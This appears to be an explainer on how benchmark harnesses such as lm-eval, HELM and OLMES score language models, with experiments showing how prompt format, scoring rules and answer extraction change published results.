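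The mutual-information rule scores each answer by how much more probable the question makes it. The program calculates the answer's log-likelihood a second time, with only a placeholder such as "Answer:" in place of the question, and subtracts this from the first value. The last row of the table uses assumed second values of −9.0 for "Paris" and −10.0 for "the city of Lyon". If the second value for the longer phrase had been −12.0, its score would have been 8.0 and it would have won. OpenAI used this rule for a few of GPT-3's tests, and lm-eval offers it as `acc_mutual_info`.

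In most tests, GPT-3's developers divided each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains why lm-eval does not report this score. Two models could assign the same probability to every text and still get different scores, only because their tokenizers split it differently. In the example, a tokenizer that split "Paris" into two tokens would raise its average from −2.0 to −1.0, level with Lyon. Dividing by bytes avoids this problem because an answer has the same number of bytes for every model.

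In lm-eval's output, `acc` is the share of questions for which the correct answer has the highest raw sum. `acc_norm` first divides each sum by the answer's length, which Biderman and colleagues say is measured in bytes. In the source code for the upcoming version 0.5, published with the LM Evaluation Harness documentation, `acc_norm` appears to divide by characters instead, and a separate metric called `acc_bytes` divides by bytes. The two metrics give the same result for plain English text, but they can rank the options differently when only some of them contain accented letters or other characters that take up several bytes.

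A single run produces both `acc` and `acc_norm`, so a developer can publish whichever is higher. If a card lists only "ARC, 25-shot", the reader has to guess which one was used.

Letter format avoids the problem of length because each answer is one letter, normally one token. The program also needs only one pass per question, because it can look up the probabilities of A, B, C and D in the same prediction. In cloze format, it needs a separate pass for each option longer than one token.

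lm-eval records each answer's log-likelihood and whether every token in the answer was the model's most probable next token. If so, the model would have written exactly this answer by always picking the most probable token. LAMBADA, a benchmark in which models predict the last word of a passage, relies on this check.

All of these methods require the model's probabilities. Anyone can get them from an open-weight model, but many commercial services return only text. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) lists the chat interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic as supporting only generation. A developer who compares an open-weight model with a closed one often has to choose between testing both by generation, which may not suit a base model, and comparing scores from two different methods.

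### Where the prompt ends and the answer begins

The calculation assumes that the program can tokenize the prompt and the answer separately and then join the tokens. Most tokenizers do not guarantee that this gives the same tokens as tokenizing the whole text at once. In ordinary writing, a space is usually part of the same token as the word after it, so "Answer: Paris" might become "Answer", ":" and " Paris", with the space at the start of the last token.

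If the prompt ends in a space, the program has to score "Paris" without a leading space, after a token that is only a space. Such sequences are rare in training data, so the model may give the right answer a low probability because of the spacing. lm-eval avoids this by moving any space at the end of the prompt to the start of the answer. Biderman and colleagues expect this to handle the vast majority of cases. Another remedy is "token healing", which removes the last token of the prompt and lets the model choose again among tokens that start with the same characters.

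Spaces still cause errors in individual tests. The notes for version 0.4.10 of *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, by Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, list a fix for stray spaces in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and another for the separator before the answer in multiple-choice tests. Someone who reads only the final percentage would not see either error.

### Perplexity and bits per byte

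Some tests have no questions at all. In a rolling log-likelihood request, the program gives the model a whole document and adds up the log-probabilities of all its tokens. Researchers usually convert the sum into perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(sum of log-probabilities) ÷ N)

where N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among five equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

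Some programs calculate perplexity by dividing the total loss, which is the sum of log-probabilities with its sign reversed, by the number of words or bytes instead of tokens. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from research on compressed models. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token in a script for the compression method GPTQ and 8.79 per word in lm-eval, although the total loss is the same. A researcher who compresses the model, measures 8.79 with lm-eval and compares this with the published 5.47 will wrongly conclude that compression badly damaged the model, when its performance has not changed.

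The two figures can also be used to calculate how many tokens the tokenizer needs per word. The average loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, so 8.79 corresponds to a loss of 2.174 per word and 5.47 to a loss of 1.699 per token. Dividing the first loss by the second gives 1.28 tokens per word. For OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, Batzner and colleagues report perplexities of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word, which gives 1.05 tokens per word. Llama's perplexity is half that of OPT per token but only 28% lower per word, because much of the apparent gap comes from Llama's shorter tokens.

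Bits per byte, the measure that DeepSeek used to compare base models, avoids this dependence on tokenizers:

bits per byte = (N ÷ B) × log₂(perplexity per token)

B is the length of the text in bytes. The logarithm to base 2 gives the average loss per token in bits, and multiplying by N ÷ B converts that to bits per byte. For Llama-2-7B, log₂(5.47) is 2.45 bits per token. If the text averaged 5 bytes per word, 1.28 tokens per word would mean 0.256 tokens per byte, and the model would score 0.63 bits per byte. Starting from the perplexity per word gives the same result. Biderman and colleagues also print a longer version of the formula, but an extra minus sign in it would make every score negative. lm-eval reports bits per byte and perplexity per word and per byte, but not perplexity per token.

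When a document is longer than a model's context window, lm-eval splits it and scores each piece separately. For a model with a 2,048-token window, it cuts a 4,500-token document into pieces of 2,048, 2,048 and 404 tokens. The first tokens of each piece are hard to predict because the model has little or no preceding text to work from. A model with a larger context window scores better partly because its documents are cut into fewer pieces.

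A sliding window reduces this advantage. The program moves the window forward by fewer tokens than the window holds and scores only the new ones, so most tokens have plenty of text before them. Moving a 2,048-token window forward by 512 tokens at a time takes about four times as much computation as scoring separate pieces. lm-eval uses separate pieces as a compromise between computation and accuracy, and programs with a sliding window will tend to produce lower results than lm-eval does.

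### Scoring what a model writes

In a generation request, the model writes its answer and the program has to check whether it is right, though the same answer can be worded in many ways. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem of evaluation, because the best tools for recognizing when two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem by limiting the possible answers. Other tests use people or another language model to mark the text, or run an automatic check where one exists, as with computer code. Many mathematics tests rely on answer extraction, which is inexpensive to run and repeatable but depends heavily on the wording of the output.

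The model's output has to end before the program can extract an answer. A base model given five solved questions will often answer the sixth and then make up a seventh. The task file therefore lists stop sequences, such as "Question:", and the program ends the text at the first one. The task file also sets a maximum length. If this is too short, a model that works through a problem step by step may reach the limit before giving its answer, and the program will mark it wrong. In August 2025, EleutherAI (2025) raised the limit for HRM8K, a set of mathematics tests, to 2,048 tokens.

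Sampling settings determine how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities. The simplest method always takes the most probable token. Other methods draw tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick unlikely ones. Top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach a probability of p. With random draws, the same model can answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next.

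lm-eval calls its extraction rules filters. Suppose that the correct answer to a problem is 36 and that the filter looks for a number after the words "The answer is". One model ends with "The answer is 36" and gets the point. Another writes "That makes 36 eggs", and the filter finds nothing. A looser filter could take the last number in the text. That would accept both answers, but it would read "36 eggs, or 3 dozen" as 3.

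A task can apply several filters in a row, for example to find the answer and then remove spaces. According to LM Evaluation Harness' *scoring and metrics*, the `exact_match` metric can ignore capital letters, punctuation or chosen characters when it compares the filtered answer with the correct one, so that "$1,200" matches "1200". A task can also ask the model the same question several times, and the task file determines whether the program scores the most frequent answer or only the first. If the correct answer is 36 and a model answers 35, 36, 36, 30 and 36, it is right by majority vote but wrong on its first attempt.

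A generation score depends on whether the model's answer is correct and whether it is in the expected form. Readers need both the model's text and the filter that extracts the answer from it to tell a wrong answer from a correct one in the wrong form. Generation tests are closer to how people use chat models, but log-likelihood scoring can detect some knowledge in a small or base model that writes too poorly to pass a generation test.

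### Chat templates and reasoning text

Developers train instruction-tuned models on conversations in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A chat template is the rule for adding these markers, and it differs between model families. lm-eval adds them only if the user sets the `--apply_chat_template` option. Otherwise it sends plain text, which is the format a base model needs but was rare in an instruction-tuned model's later training.

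According to LM Evaluation Harness' *CLI Reference*, turning on the template also formats each few-shot example as a separate exchange, with the question in the user's turn and the answer in the model's. The person running the test can turn this off, which puts all the examples into one long message, and can also add a system instruction, a general direction at the start of the conversation. Depending on these settings, two people can run the same task file on the same instruction-tuned model and send it noticeably different text.

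Reasoning models write out their working before they give an answer, which often contains numbers or option letters that differ from the final answer. A filter that searches the whole text may extract one of these as the answer. Since July 2025, users have been able to set an option, `think_end_token`, to the marker that ends the reasoning, and lm-eval then deletes the reasoning before it applies the filters. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval* lists the option for three of the programs that lm-eval can use to run a model.

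In May 2026 the project made the marker compulsory for anyone who turns on a model's reasoning through lm-eval's own switch. It also blocked that switch in log-likelihood tests, where the program scores the answer directly after the prompt and the model has no chance to reason. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* that such combinations had previously failed silently, giving users a score without any sign that the settings made no sense. The same release stopped passing a test's stop sequences to vLLM, a program for running models quickly, when the model reasons. A blank line can sensibly end a short answer, but it could also cut off the reasoning after its first paragraph.

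### How the project chooses its defaults

Most users run a test with whatever settings lm-eval provides, so its maintainers have a good deal of influence over published scores. Biderman and colleagues give the order in which they look for a default:

1. the procedure that people who train language models widely agree on;
2. the benchmark's official code, if it is clear and unambiguous;
3. the procedure that people who evaluate models widely agree on;
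4. the maintainers' own preference among the common procedures, starting with those in papers by people who train models.

The official code comes second because many benchmarks are older than the current way of using language models and came without code for prompting one. ARC, for example, had no such code, and its cloze format comes from the GPT-3 paper.

The maintainers of lm-eval side with people who train models, largely for practical reasons. In the maintainers' experience, trainers are harder to persuade to change their habits than people who mainly run evaluations. Many trainers also don't let outsiders use a model in the form that their report describes, so anyone who wants a comparable score has to copy their method. Trainers work with new models first and tend to know how best to test them. They are also influential enough that many users would follow them whatever lm-eval did.

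On the package page, EleutherAI's maintainers advise people not to compare scores from different papers, but they want to limit the harm when people do. At first they followed the GPT-3 paper closely, because they had written the program to compare other models with GPT-3.

Biderman and colleagues' own criticism of developers is an argument against this policy. They describe published evaluations as advertisements and complain that developers in effect grade their own homework, yet their first rule makes those developers' habits the default for everyone else. A shared default does apply to every model, so a developer cannot use it to flatter only one, though a format can still suit some models better than others. The rule is also hard to apply when developers leave out their methods. Biderman and colleagues had to infer from the scores that the makers of the Llama and Mistral models had probably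 run ARC in letter format. The order of priority is only a guideline, and the maintainers can depart from it in special cases.

### Other harnesses

Several other programs do the same job, and they differ mainly in how much they leave to the user.

| Harness | Maker | How a test is written | Main design choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-eval | EleutherAI | A settings file, or Python code for complicated tests | Runs any benchmark; users can change every default |
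| HELM | Stanford University | Separate parts for the data, the prompt and the metrics | Offers fixed sets of tests with the same prompts for all models |
| lighteval | Hugging Face | A Python configuration with a function that builds the prompt | Runs the same test through several programs for running models |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Python code that combines a dataset, a "solver" and a scorer | The solver can include tools and many steps, which suits tests of agents |
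| OpenCompass | Shanghai AI Laboratory | A Python configuration with a prompt template, a scoring method and an evaluator | Offers a prescribed set of tests; file names include a code derived from the prompt |

HELM and lm-eval differ most clearly in how they handle format. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues use generic prompts with five examples and do not adapt them to each model and test. For chat models such as GPT-4, they added a wrapper that tells the model to follow the format of the examples. A correct answer in the wrong format still loses the point. They justify this by arguing that format matters when another program has to read the output, though not when a person does. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below GPT-4 on this test, which they attribute to Turbo following instructions less well. A test with a more forgiving filter might have reversed that ranking.

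HELM Lite also shows that tests with the same benchmark name can differ substantially. Its version of MMLU covers only 5 of the 57 subjects, and each test in HELM Lite has at most 1,000 questions. HELM Lite ranks models by mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over the tests. A model's mean win rate can change when Stanford adds another model to the list, even if nobody reruns the first one. HELM Lite omits perplexity, which the original HELM measured, because the probabilities from newer commercial models are often unavailable.

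Hugging Face's *Lighteval documentation* describes a test configuration that names the dataset, the metrics, the stop sequences and a version number. An lm-eval task file contains much the same items, but lighteval creates the prompt with a Python function instead of a template. A function can handle more complicated data, while a template is easier for non-programmers to check.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

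The latest stable release of lm-eval is version 0.4.12, from 11 May 2026. During 2025 the project added support for removing reasoning text and for SGLang, another program for running models quickly. In December it introduced new commands and a way to store all of a run's settings in one file. It also stopped bundling the software that runs models with lm-eval. Users now choose which of these programs to install, so it is more important to state which one was used to produce a score.

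Version 0.4.12 added four more ways to run a model and several benchmarks, including InfiniteBench, which tests models on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. For anyone comparing scores, the corrections in the release notes are more important:

- In RACE, a reading test, the prompt had dropped the body of the question.
- In GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a clean-up step had damaged answers that contained brackets, including mathematical expressions.
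- In MMLU-Pro, the answers to the few-shot examples had ended up in the user's turn when a chat template was on.
- A function that should have returned the median had returned an arbitrary value.

Sutawika and colleagues do not say how much these errors changed scores. The effect may be small for a strong model, which can often infer what a damaged question means. But scores from before and after the correction come from different tests.

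A preview of version 0.5 of LM Evaluation Harness lets users switch a test to another format by adding a suffix to its name, according to the project's *Prompt Formats*. `arc_easy@cloze` scores the text of each answer, and `arc_easy@mcqa` scores the letters. The suffix `@generate` makes the model write its answer, and `@cot` makes it write its answer with step-by-step reasoning. Existing task files still work, according to the *Migration Guide*. The suffixes make it much easier to measure how sensitive a model is to format, but they also make it easier to try all four formats and publish the best score, so a report needs to give the suffix as well as the test's name.

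### What a repeatable run report contains

For someone else to repeat a run, the report has to include everything that could change the text sent to the model, the model's output or the way the program marked it:

- the exact model and revision, whether it is a base or instruction-tuned model, and the numerical precision or compression;
- the program that ran the model, with its version and the batch size, meaning how many requests it processed at once;
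- the version of lm-eval, the name and version of the task, any format suffix and any changes to the task file;
- the number of few-shot examples, where they came from and the random seeds;
- whether the chat template was on, the system instruction, and whether the examples were separate turns;
- for generation, the temperature and other sampling settings, the maximum length, the stop sequences and the number of attempts per question;
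- whether the model reasoned before answering, and the marker used to remove the reasoning;
- the filter and the metric, for example `acc` or `acc_norm`;
- the number of questions, if the run did not include all of them.

Some settings are easy to overlook because lm-eval fills them in. It sets four random seeds, by default 0 for Python and 1234 for two numerical libraries and the choice of examples. The program that runs the model also matters, because vLLM's output occasionally differs from that of Hugging Face's own library, which EleutherAI treats as the reference. The `--limit` option, meant only for trying out a set-up, restricts a run to a few questions per task, but its results look much like those of a full run.

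A reader cannot tell from the settings how the tester arrived at them. Biderman and colleagues also want researchers to disclose how much they worked on the prompts and for which models, since a comparison is unfair if they tried fifty versions of a prompt for one model and a single version for the other. They ask researchers to mark clearly any score copied from another paper.

Batzner and colleagues propose a standard file format for such reports, with programs that convert logs from lm-eval, HELM and Inspect into it. Each file records who ran the test, whether they also developed the model, how they accessed it, the generation settings, and whether a higher or lower score is better. If a setting is unknown, the file marks it as missing instead of filling in a default. This keeps old and incomplete results usable, but nobody can repeat a run from a file that lacks most of the settings.

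Logged samples are the most useful addition to any report. With the `--log_samples` option, lm-eval saves every prompt and response. Other researchers can look for answers that the filter missed, try a different filter or recalculate the score without running the model again. They can also check how the program marked a commercial model's answers after the company has withdrawn the model.

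## The same model under different prompts and scoring rules

Readers of a model card need to know which test settings affect the score. Researchers can find out by giving one model the same questions several times and changing only the procedure. Because the model's parameters stay fixed, any change in the score comes from the procedure, apart from some randomness in how models generate text. These experiments measure how much a score changes, but they can't establish which score is right. Several used models that newer ones have long surpassed, so the scores below are evidence about testing rather than about what models can do today.

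### Three programs for one benchmark

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that the leaderboard ran lm-eval, while Meta had adapted the code written by MMLU's creators. Hugging Face ran eight models through both programs and through the version of MMLU in Stanford's HELM.

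All three programs showed the model five solved examples. Their prompts differed slightly: lm-eval left out the opening line that names the subject, for instance, and put the word "Choices:" before the options. They differed more in what they took as the model's answer:

- The original code took the most probable of the four letters, even if the model would rather have written something else.
- HELM let the model write, and gave the point only if it wrote the correct letter.
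- The January 2023 version of lm-eval compared the probabilities of the full answers, each with its letter, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch".

| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
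| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B scores 7.8 points above Falcon-40B with the original code and 6.6 above it with HELM, but 3.9 below it with lm-eval. LLaMA-30B also falls behind Falcon-40B with lm-eval. Lm-eval's method raises the scores of the weakest models and lowers those of the strongest, so the gap between the best and worst of the eight models shrinks from 38 points to 19. Someone who trained an exact copy of LLaMA-65B and tested it with lm-eval would get a score 15 points below Meta's published figure and might well conclude that the training had failed.

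Hugging Face considered whether the fairest program is the one that gives the highest average score, because it brings out the most ability. They said the original code wins by that rule, although HELM's average is slightly higher in their own results (42.6% against 42.3%). They also worried that the original code helps weak models by allowing only four possible answers, but there is little sign of this in the results. The two programs' scores never differ by more than 2.4 points, probably because five examples were enough to teach most models to answer with a letter.

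The lm-eval contributors soon changed their MMLU test to match the original code. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from the scoring and how much from the wording, because lm-eval's earlier version differed from the original in both.

### Why weak and strong models suit opposite formats

Biderman and colleagues separated the effect of the scoring rule from that of the prompt on MMLU. They gave five base models the same prompt, with the options listed and no solved examples, and scored the models once by the answer letters and once by the answer text. On ARC-Challenge, they compared cloze format with letter format, which changed both the prompt and the scoring rule.

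| Model | ARC-Challenge, cloze | ARC-Challenge, letters | MMLU, answer text | MMLU, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 24.5% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% | 29.1% | 25.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% | 48.3% | 58.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% | 59.7% | 67.1% |

The margin of error is just under 3 points on ARC-Challenge and 0.8 on MMLU. On ARC-Challenge, Mixtral scores almost 25 points higher in letter format than in cloze format, while GPT-NeoX falls to about the level of guessing. Falcon-7B and Llama-2-7B are too close to separate in cloze format but 17 points apart in letter format. In the MMLU columns, the model received the same text in both runs, so scoring alone can move a result by 10 points.

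Switching from cloze format to letters lowered GPT-NeoX's score even more on ARC-Easy, the simpler half of the benchmark, from 72.4% to 26.5%. Biderman and colleagues read the model's output and found that it was failing to follow the format. They argue that if the GPT-3 paper had made the letter format standard for such tests, researchers might have dismissed the Pile, GPT-NeoX's training text, as worthless and spent months looking for the wrong fault.

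To answer with a letter, a model has to pick the right option and then match it to its label. A base model gets little practice at this from ordinary text. The cloze format only requires the right answer to be a likely continuation of the question, which is closer to what the model learned in training.

The simplicity of the cloze format limits strong models. The model never sees the options together, so it can't compare them, and an option like "none of the above" makes no sense. A correct answer in unusual words may also get a low probability because the model would have phrased it differently.

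In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested versions of OLMo-7B-0424, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), saved at many points in its training. Its MMLU score in letter format stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, then rose past its cloze score, which levelled off. A developer who tracked only the letter format would have seen no progress until then, followed by a sudden improvement.

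The effect of answer format on ARC-Challenge scores differed between weak and strong models. Of 15 base models, the weakest eight scored near chance in letter format but above chance in cloze format. Llama 3 70B, the strongest, scored 93.7% in letter format and 69.0% in cloze format, so its error rate was almost five times as high in cloze format.

Letter format adds another variable, the order of the options. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes both formats as common and deals with option order by listing the options once in their original order and once reversed.

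### OLMES and its revisions

Gu and colleagues began with a conflict between published scores. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, Llama 2 13B scored 59.4% on ARC-Challenge and Llama 3 8B scored 60.2%. On Meta's model card for Llama 3, they scored 67.6% and 78.6%. Both sources described the test as 25-shot, but the leaderboard used cloze format and Meta used answer letters. Someone deciding whether to switch to the newer model would have seen it lead by 0.8 points in one source and 11 points in the other.

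Gu and colleagues proposed a remedy called OLMES, the Open Language Model Evaluation Standard, which fixes every setting for ten multiple-choice benchmarks and gives a reason for each choice. It covers only base models. For each benchmark, every model gets the same five solved examples, which Gu and colleagues selected by hand from the training questions. They kept the answers balanced, to avoid a set in which four of the five are A, and stopped at five because earlier studies had found little benefit from more. They also put a space before each option's letter so that it is the same token the model must produce after "Answer:".

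To choose a correction for answer length in cloze format, Gu and colleagues scored all 15 models on every benchmark with four of the rules from the previous section: the raw sum, the average per token, the average per character and mutual information. Mutual information gave the best score for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and for 10 on ARC-Challenge. They attribute this to the odd wording of some answers, such as "Whirlpool bath" where "Bathtub" would be more likely. The average per character gave the best score for all 15 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest ending to a passage, and for 13 on ARC-Easy.

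OLMES therefore sets the rule benchmark by benchmark. On MMLU, mutual information was best for eight models and dividing by characters for seven, but Gu and colleagues chose characters because mutual information needs extra computation. Using one rule per benchmark, rather than the best rule for each model, lowered scores by only 1.1 points on BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, and by 0.6 or less elsewhere. The BoolQ loss is partly an accident of wording, since dividing by characters helps some models there only because "yes" is one letter longer than "no".

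Format makes a much larger difference. Under OLMES, the tester runs each benchmark in both formats and keeps the higher score, so small and large models can appear in the same table without an obvious disadvantage to either. This rule slightly favours lucky results. If a model were equally good in both formats and the two results varied independently, the higher score would on average be almost a percentage point too high on a test of 1,000 questions.

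Unlike lm-eval, OLMES averages MMLU scores by subject. Gu and colleagues found that this usually makes little difference, but Biderman and colleagues report a difference of several points.

Ai2 has since used OLMES for its own models and changed it as they improved. For *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), its report on the OLMo 2 models, Ai2 ran MMLU only in letter format. All the relevant models scored much higher in that format, so running both would have used more computation without changing the results.

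OLMES tests a model on a sample of 1,000 questions when a benchmark has more than 1,500. Gu and colleagues justified this by arguing that prompt format matters more than sampling error. For *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 measured the noise in each benchmark, using the last 50 saved versions of OLMo 2 13B and ten outside models, and returned to full question sets where it could. The two decisions are compatible because format differences are the larger problem when two laboratories test in different ways, while a developer comparing two versions of its own model keeps the format constant, so the main remaining problem is noise.

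Ai2 also dropped BoolQ, because models kept switching between favouring the more common answer and the less common one. For small models, which score at chance on many tests, Ai2 now measures bits per byte on the correct answers. The collection has grown to 43 tasks, plus four benchmarks that Ai2 held out until the models were finished. In June 2026 Ai2 released a new program, described in its *olmo-eval* (2026), that reports each score with a standard error and the smallest difference distinguishable from noise.

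### A single character between the examples

Testers usually state how many examples they included in a prompt but seldom which character they used to separate them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only that character. For models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, MMLU scores varied by as much as 23% in either direction, and the researchers could put any of the models in first place by choosing the separator. Larger models' scores varied no less than those of smaller ones. Naming the separator in the prompt made results more stable.

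This experiment is better evidence of what a dishonest tester could do than of how much two honest testers' scores would differ. Most testers separate examples with blank lines, as OLMES does. Gu and colleagues found that OLMES scores stayed stable when they made small, natural changes to the wording or picked other examples, though they expected unnatural prompts to change scores more.

Some of the variation in accuracy across prompts may come from the scoring method rather than the model. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compares the usual log-likelihood scoring and fixed answer-extraction rules with a second language model that judges whether each answer is correct. In one case, using the judge reduced the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across prompts from 0.28 to 0.005. On NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, the correlation between model rankings under different prompts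 rose from 0.40 to 0.87. Average accuracy also rose, which suggests that the fixed rules had been rejecting correct answers. Carefully written rules were about as stable as the judge, so testers may not need a second model to get consistent scores.

A judge is also a language model with a prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that replacing a fixed scoring rule with a judge may move the sensitivity to prompt wording from the tested model to the judge, and that testers should measure how often rewording the judge's instructions changes its verdicts.

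### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

Marking problems persist with newer models. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks totaling 48,662 questions. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general open-weight models and four built for security work. The researchers ran each benchmark as released, filling in missing settings where necessary, and then again in a standardized form with the same questions and correct answers.

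Where possible, the researchers saved the models' outputs and changed only the marking, so differences in what the models wrote could not affect the comparison. One of the benchmarks, RedSage-Bench, has three rules for marking multiple-choice answers, and its makers did not say which is official. Exact match requires the output to be only the correct letter, prefix match requires it to start with that letter, and the third rule searches it for a letter that fits a pattern.

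| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Pattern search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| RedSage-Qwen3-8B | 10.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Primus-Merged-8B | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% |

Primus-Merged often gave the correct letter followed by an explanation, so its score rises by 79.7 points when the explanation is ignored. For five of the ten models, scores under the three rules differ by no more than two points. Scores are distorted mainly for models whose usual answer format doesn't match the rule, so a tester who starts with one of the other models could easily miss the problem.

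Other faults lay in how the programs ran the models. RedSage-Bench stops a model at the first line break, and Qwen3.6 produced one in its reasoning before answering. It scored 0.0% with this rule and 85.9% after the researchers removed the rule and allowed enough room for the reasoning. SecEval allows only five tokens per answer, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The program then searched the error messages for answer letters, and accidental matches gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

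Another program left unreadable answers out of the total. Gemma 4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions about software weaknesses. Both were correct, so it scored 100%. It would have scored 0.2% if all the questions had counted.

A reader can catch some of these errors without running anything. On a multiple-choice test, a score near zero is far below what guessing would earn, and almost always means that the program failed to read the answers. Errors that leave a believable score are harder to spot. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma 4 scored 86.6% when the program compared the probabilities of the answer letters, but a still believable 45.7% when the model had to write its answer. Qwen3.6 scored an equally believable 59.2% by the first method and 85.9% by the second.

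Under the standardized procedure, nine of the ten models, all but GPT-5.4, moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. On the security questions from MMLU, the four specialist models fell by three to seven places and Gemma 4 rose by six. That test has only 100 questions, but resampling the questions rarely reversed a shift of three places or more on any benchmark. On CyberMetric, scores ranged from 1.0% to 96.8% with the released program and from 85.2% to 96.2% with the standardized one. Most of the apparent difference in security knowledge came from the prompt and the way the released program read the answers. Several models had trouble with an instruction that contained "ANSWER: X", where X stood for the letter they were supposed to supply.

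Berriche and colleagues do not present their version as the correct one. It uses a language model as judge, although a second judge matched 99.6% of its verdicts. They also had to decide whether to count unreadable answers as wrong and whether to have models write answers at all, and others could reasonably decide differently. Of 72 settings the researchers checked, the benchmark makers' documentation left 36 unspecified and conflicted with the released code on another 8.

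### One prompt for all, or the best prompt for each

Testers disagree about whether to give every model the same prompt, because models respond to the same prompt so differently. Biderman and colleagues recommend using identical prompts unless there is a good reason not to, and advise against tuning a prompt for any one model. This keeps developers from putting the most effort into the prompt for their own model. A shared prompt also takes fewer resources and is easier for others to rerun.

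But a shared prompt can favour some models by accident. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) collects earlier findings that the best template for one model does not carry over to others, even in the same family, and that harmless reformatting can move models by up to eight places on a leaderboard. Developers can also train for a fixed prompt, and Biderman and colleagues describe people adjusting models to the separators that one leaderboard used. *Models Know Models Best* (2026), which compares cloze and letter formats across 22 models, proposes testing each model in the format that suits it best.

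The case for giving each model its own prompt is strongest for a company building a product. The company will adapt its prompt to whichever model it buys, so it needs to know how well each model performs with an adapted prompt. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, tested five models this way on three public benchmarks and five sets of tasks from the software company SAP. A program rewrote the instructions for each model, using GPT-4o to suggest changes and keeping only those that raised the score on separate validation questions.

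The new prompts often changed the models' ranking. Sadjoli and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Tau averaged 0.23 between the rankings under the old and new prompts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters replaced a closed model in first place.

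Five models form only ten pairs, so an average of 0.23 means about four pairs switched order, and some of those may have been nearly tied. The researchers did not repeat the optimization to see whether it would produce the same order. They also withheld the models' names, which makes the result hard to check. The ranking barely changed on a task of sorting requests to a digital assistant, where the models already did well.

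In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on seven benchmarks, using HELM's usual prompt and four alternatives. Taking the best prompt for each model raised accuracy by 6 points on average and changed the models' ranking on five of the benchmarks. This somewhat overstates the gain, because they picked the best prompt by its score on the test itself.

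The averages for each method show where the improvement came from:

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| HELM's usual prompt | 60.5% |
| The same instruction in a new layout | 61.4% |
| The new layout, with a request to reason step by step | 66.2% |
| Automatic search for better examples and instructions | 66.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement in scores came from asking the models to reason, which a tester can do in the same words for every model. Automatic prompt search added almost nothing on average and sometimes lowered scores. On MMLU-Pro, one search method reduced Llama 3.3 70B's score from 64.7% with HELM's prompt to 56.5%.

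MMLU-Pro also shows how a shared prompt can be unfair. With HELM's prompt, o3 Mini scored 77.1% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 76.3%. When both had to reason step by step, Claude scored 79.7% and o3 Mini 76.2%. o3 Mini is a reasoning model, so it was probably already reasoning through the questions under HELM's prompt, while Claude was not. The margins of error are around 3 points, so neither order is certain, but Claude moved ahead without a prompt written specially for it.

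A fair comparison therefore depends more on giving every model the same opportunities than on using identical wording. OLMES does this on a small scale by allowing each model only two formats. A tester who tunes prompts can give each model the same number of attempts and choose between them using questions that don't count toward the final score. A model card that compares a tuned score for the developer's own model with default scores for its rivals is unfair, even if every number is accurate.

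Testers can also run a benchmark with many prompts and record the spread of scores. lm-eval includes tools for this, which were first developed for the BigScience research workshop. If one model leads under nearly all the prompts, the choice of prompt matters little to the comparison.

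## Agent tests, where the surrounding software changes the score

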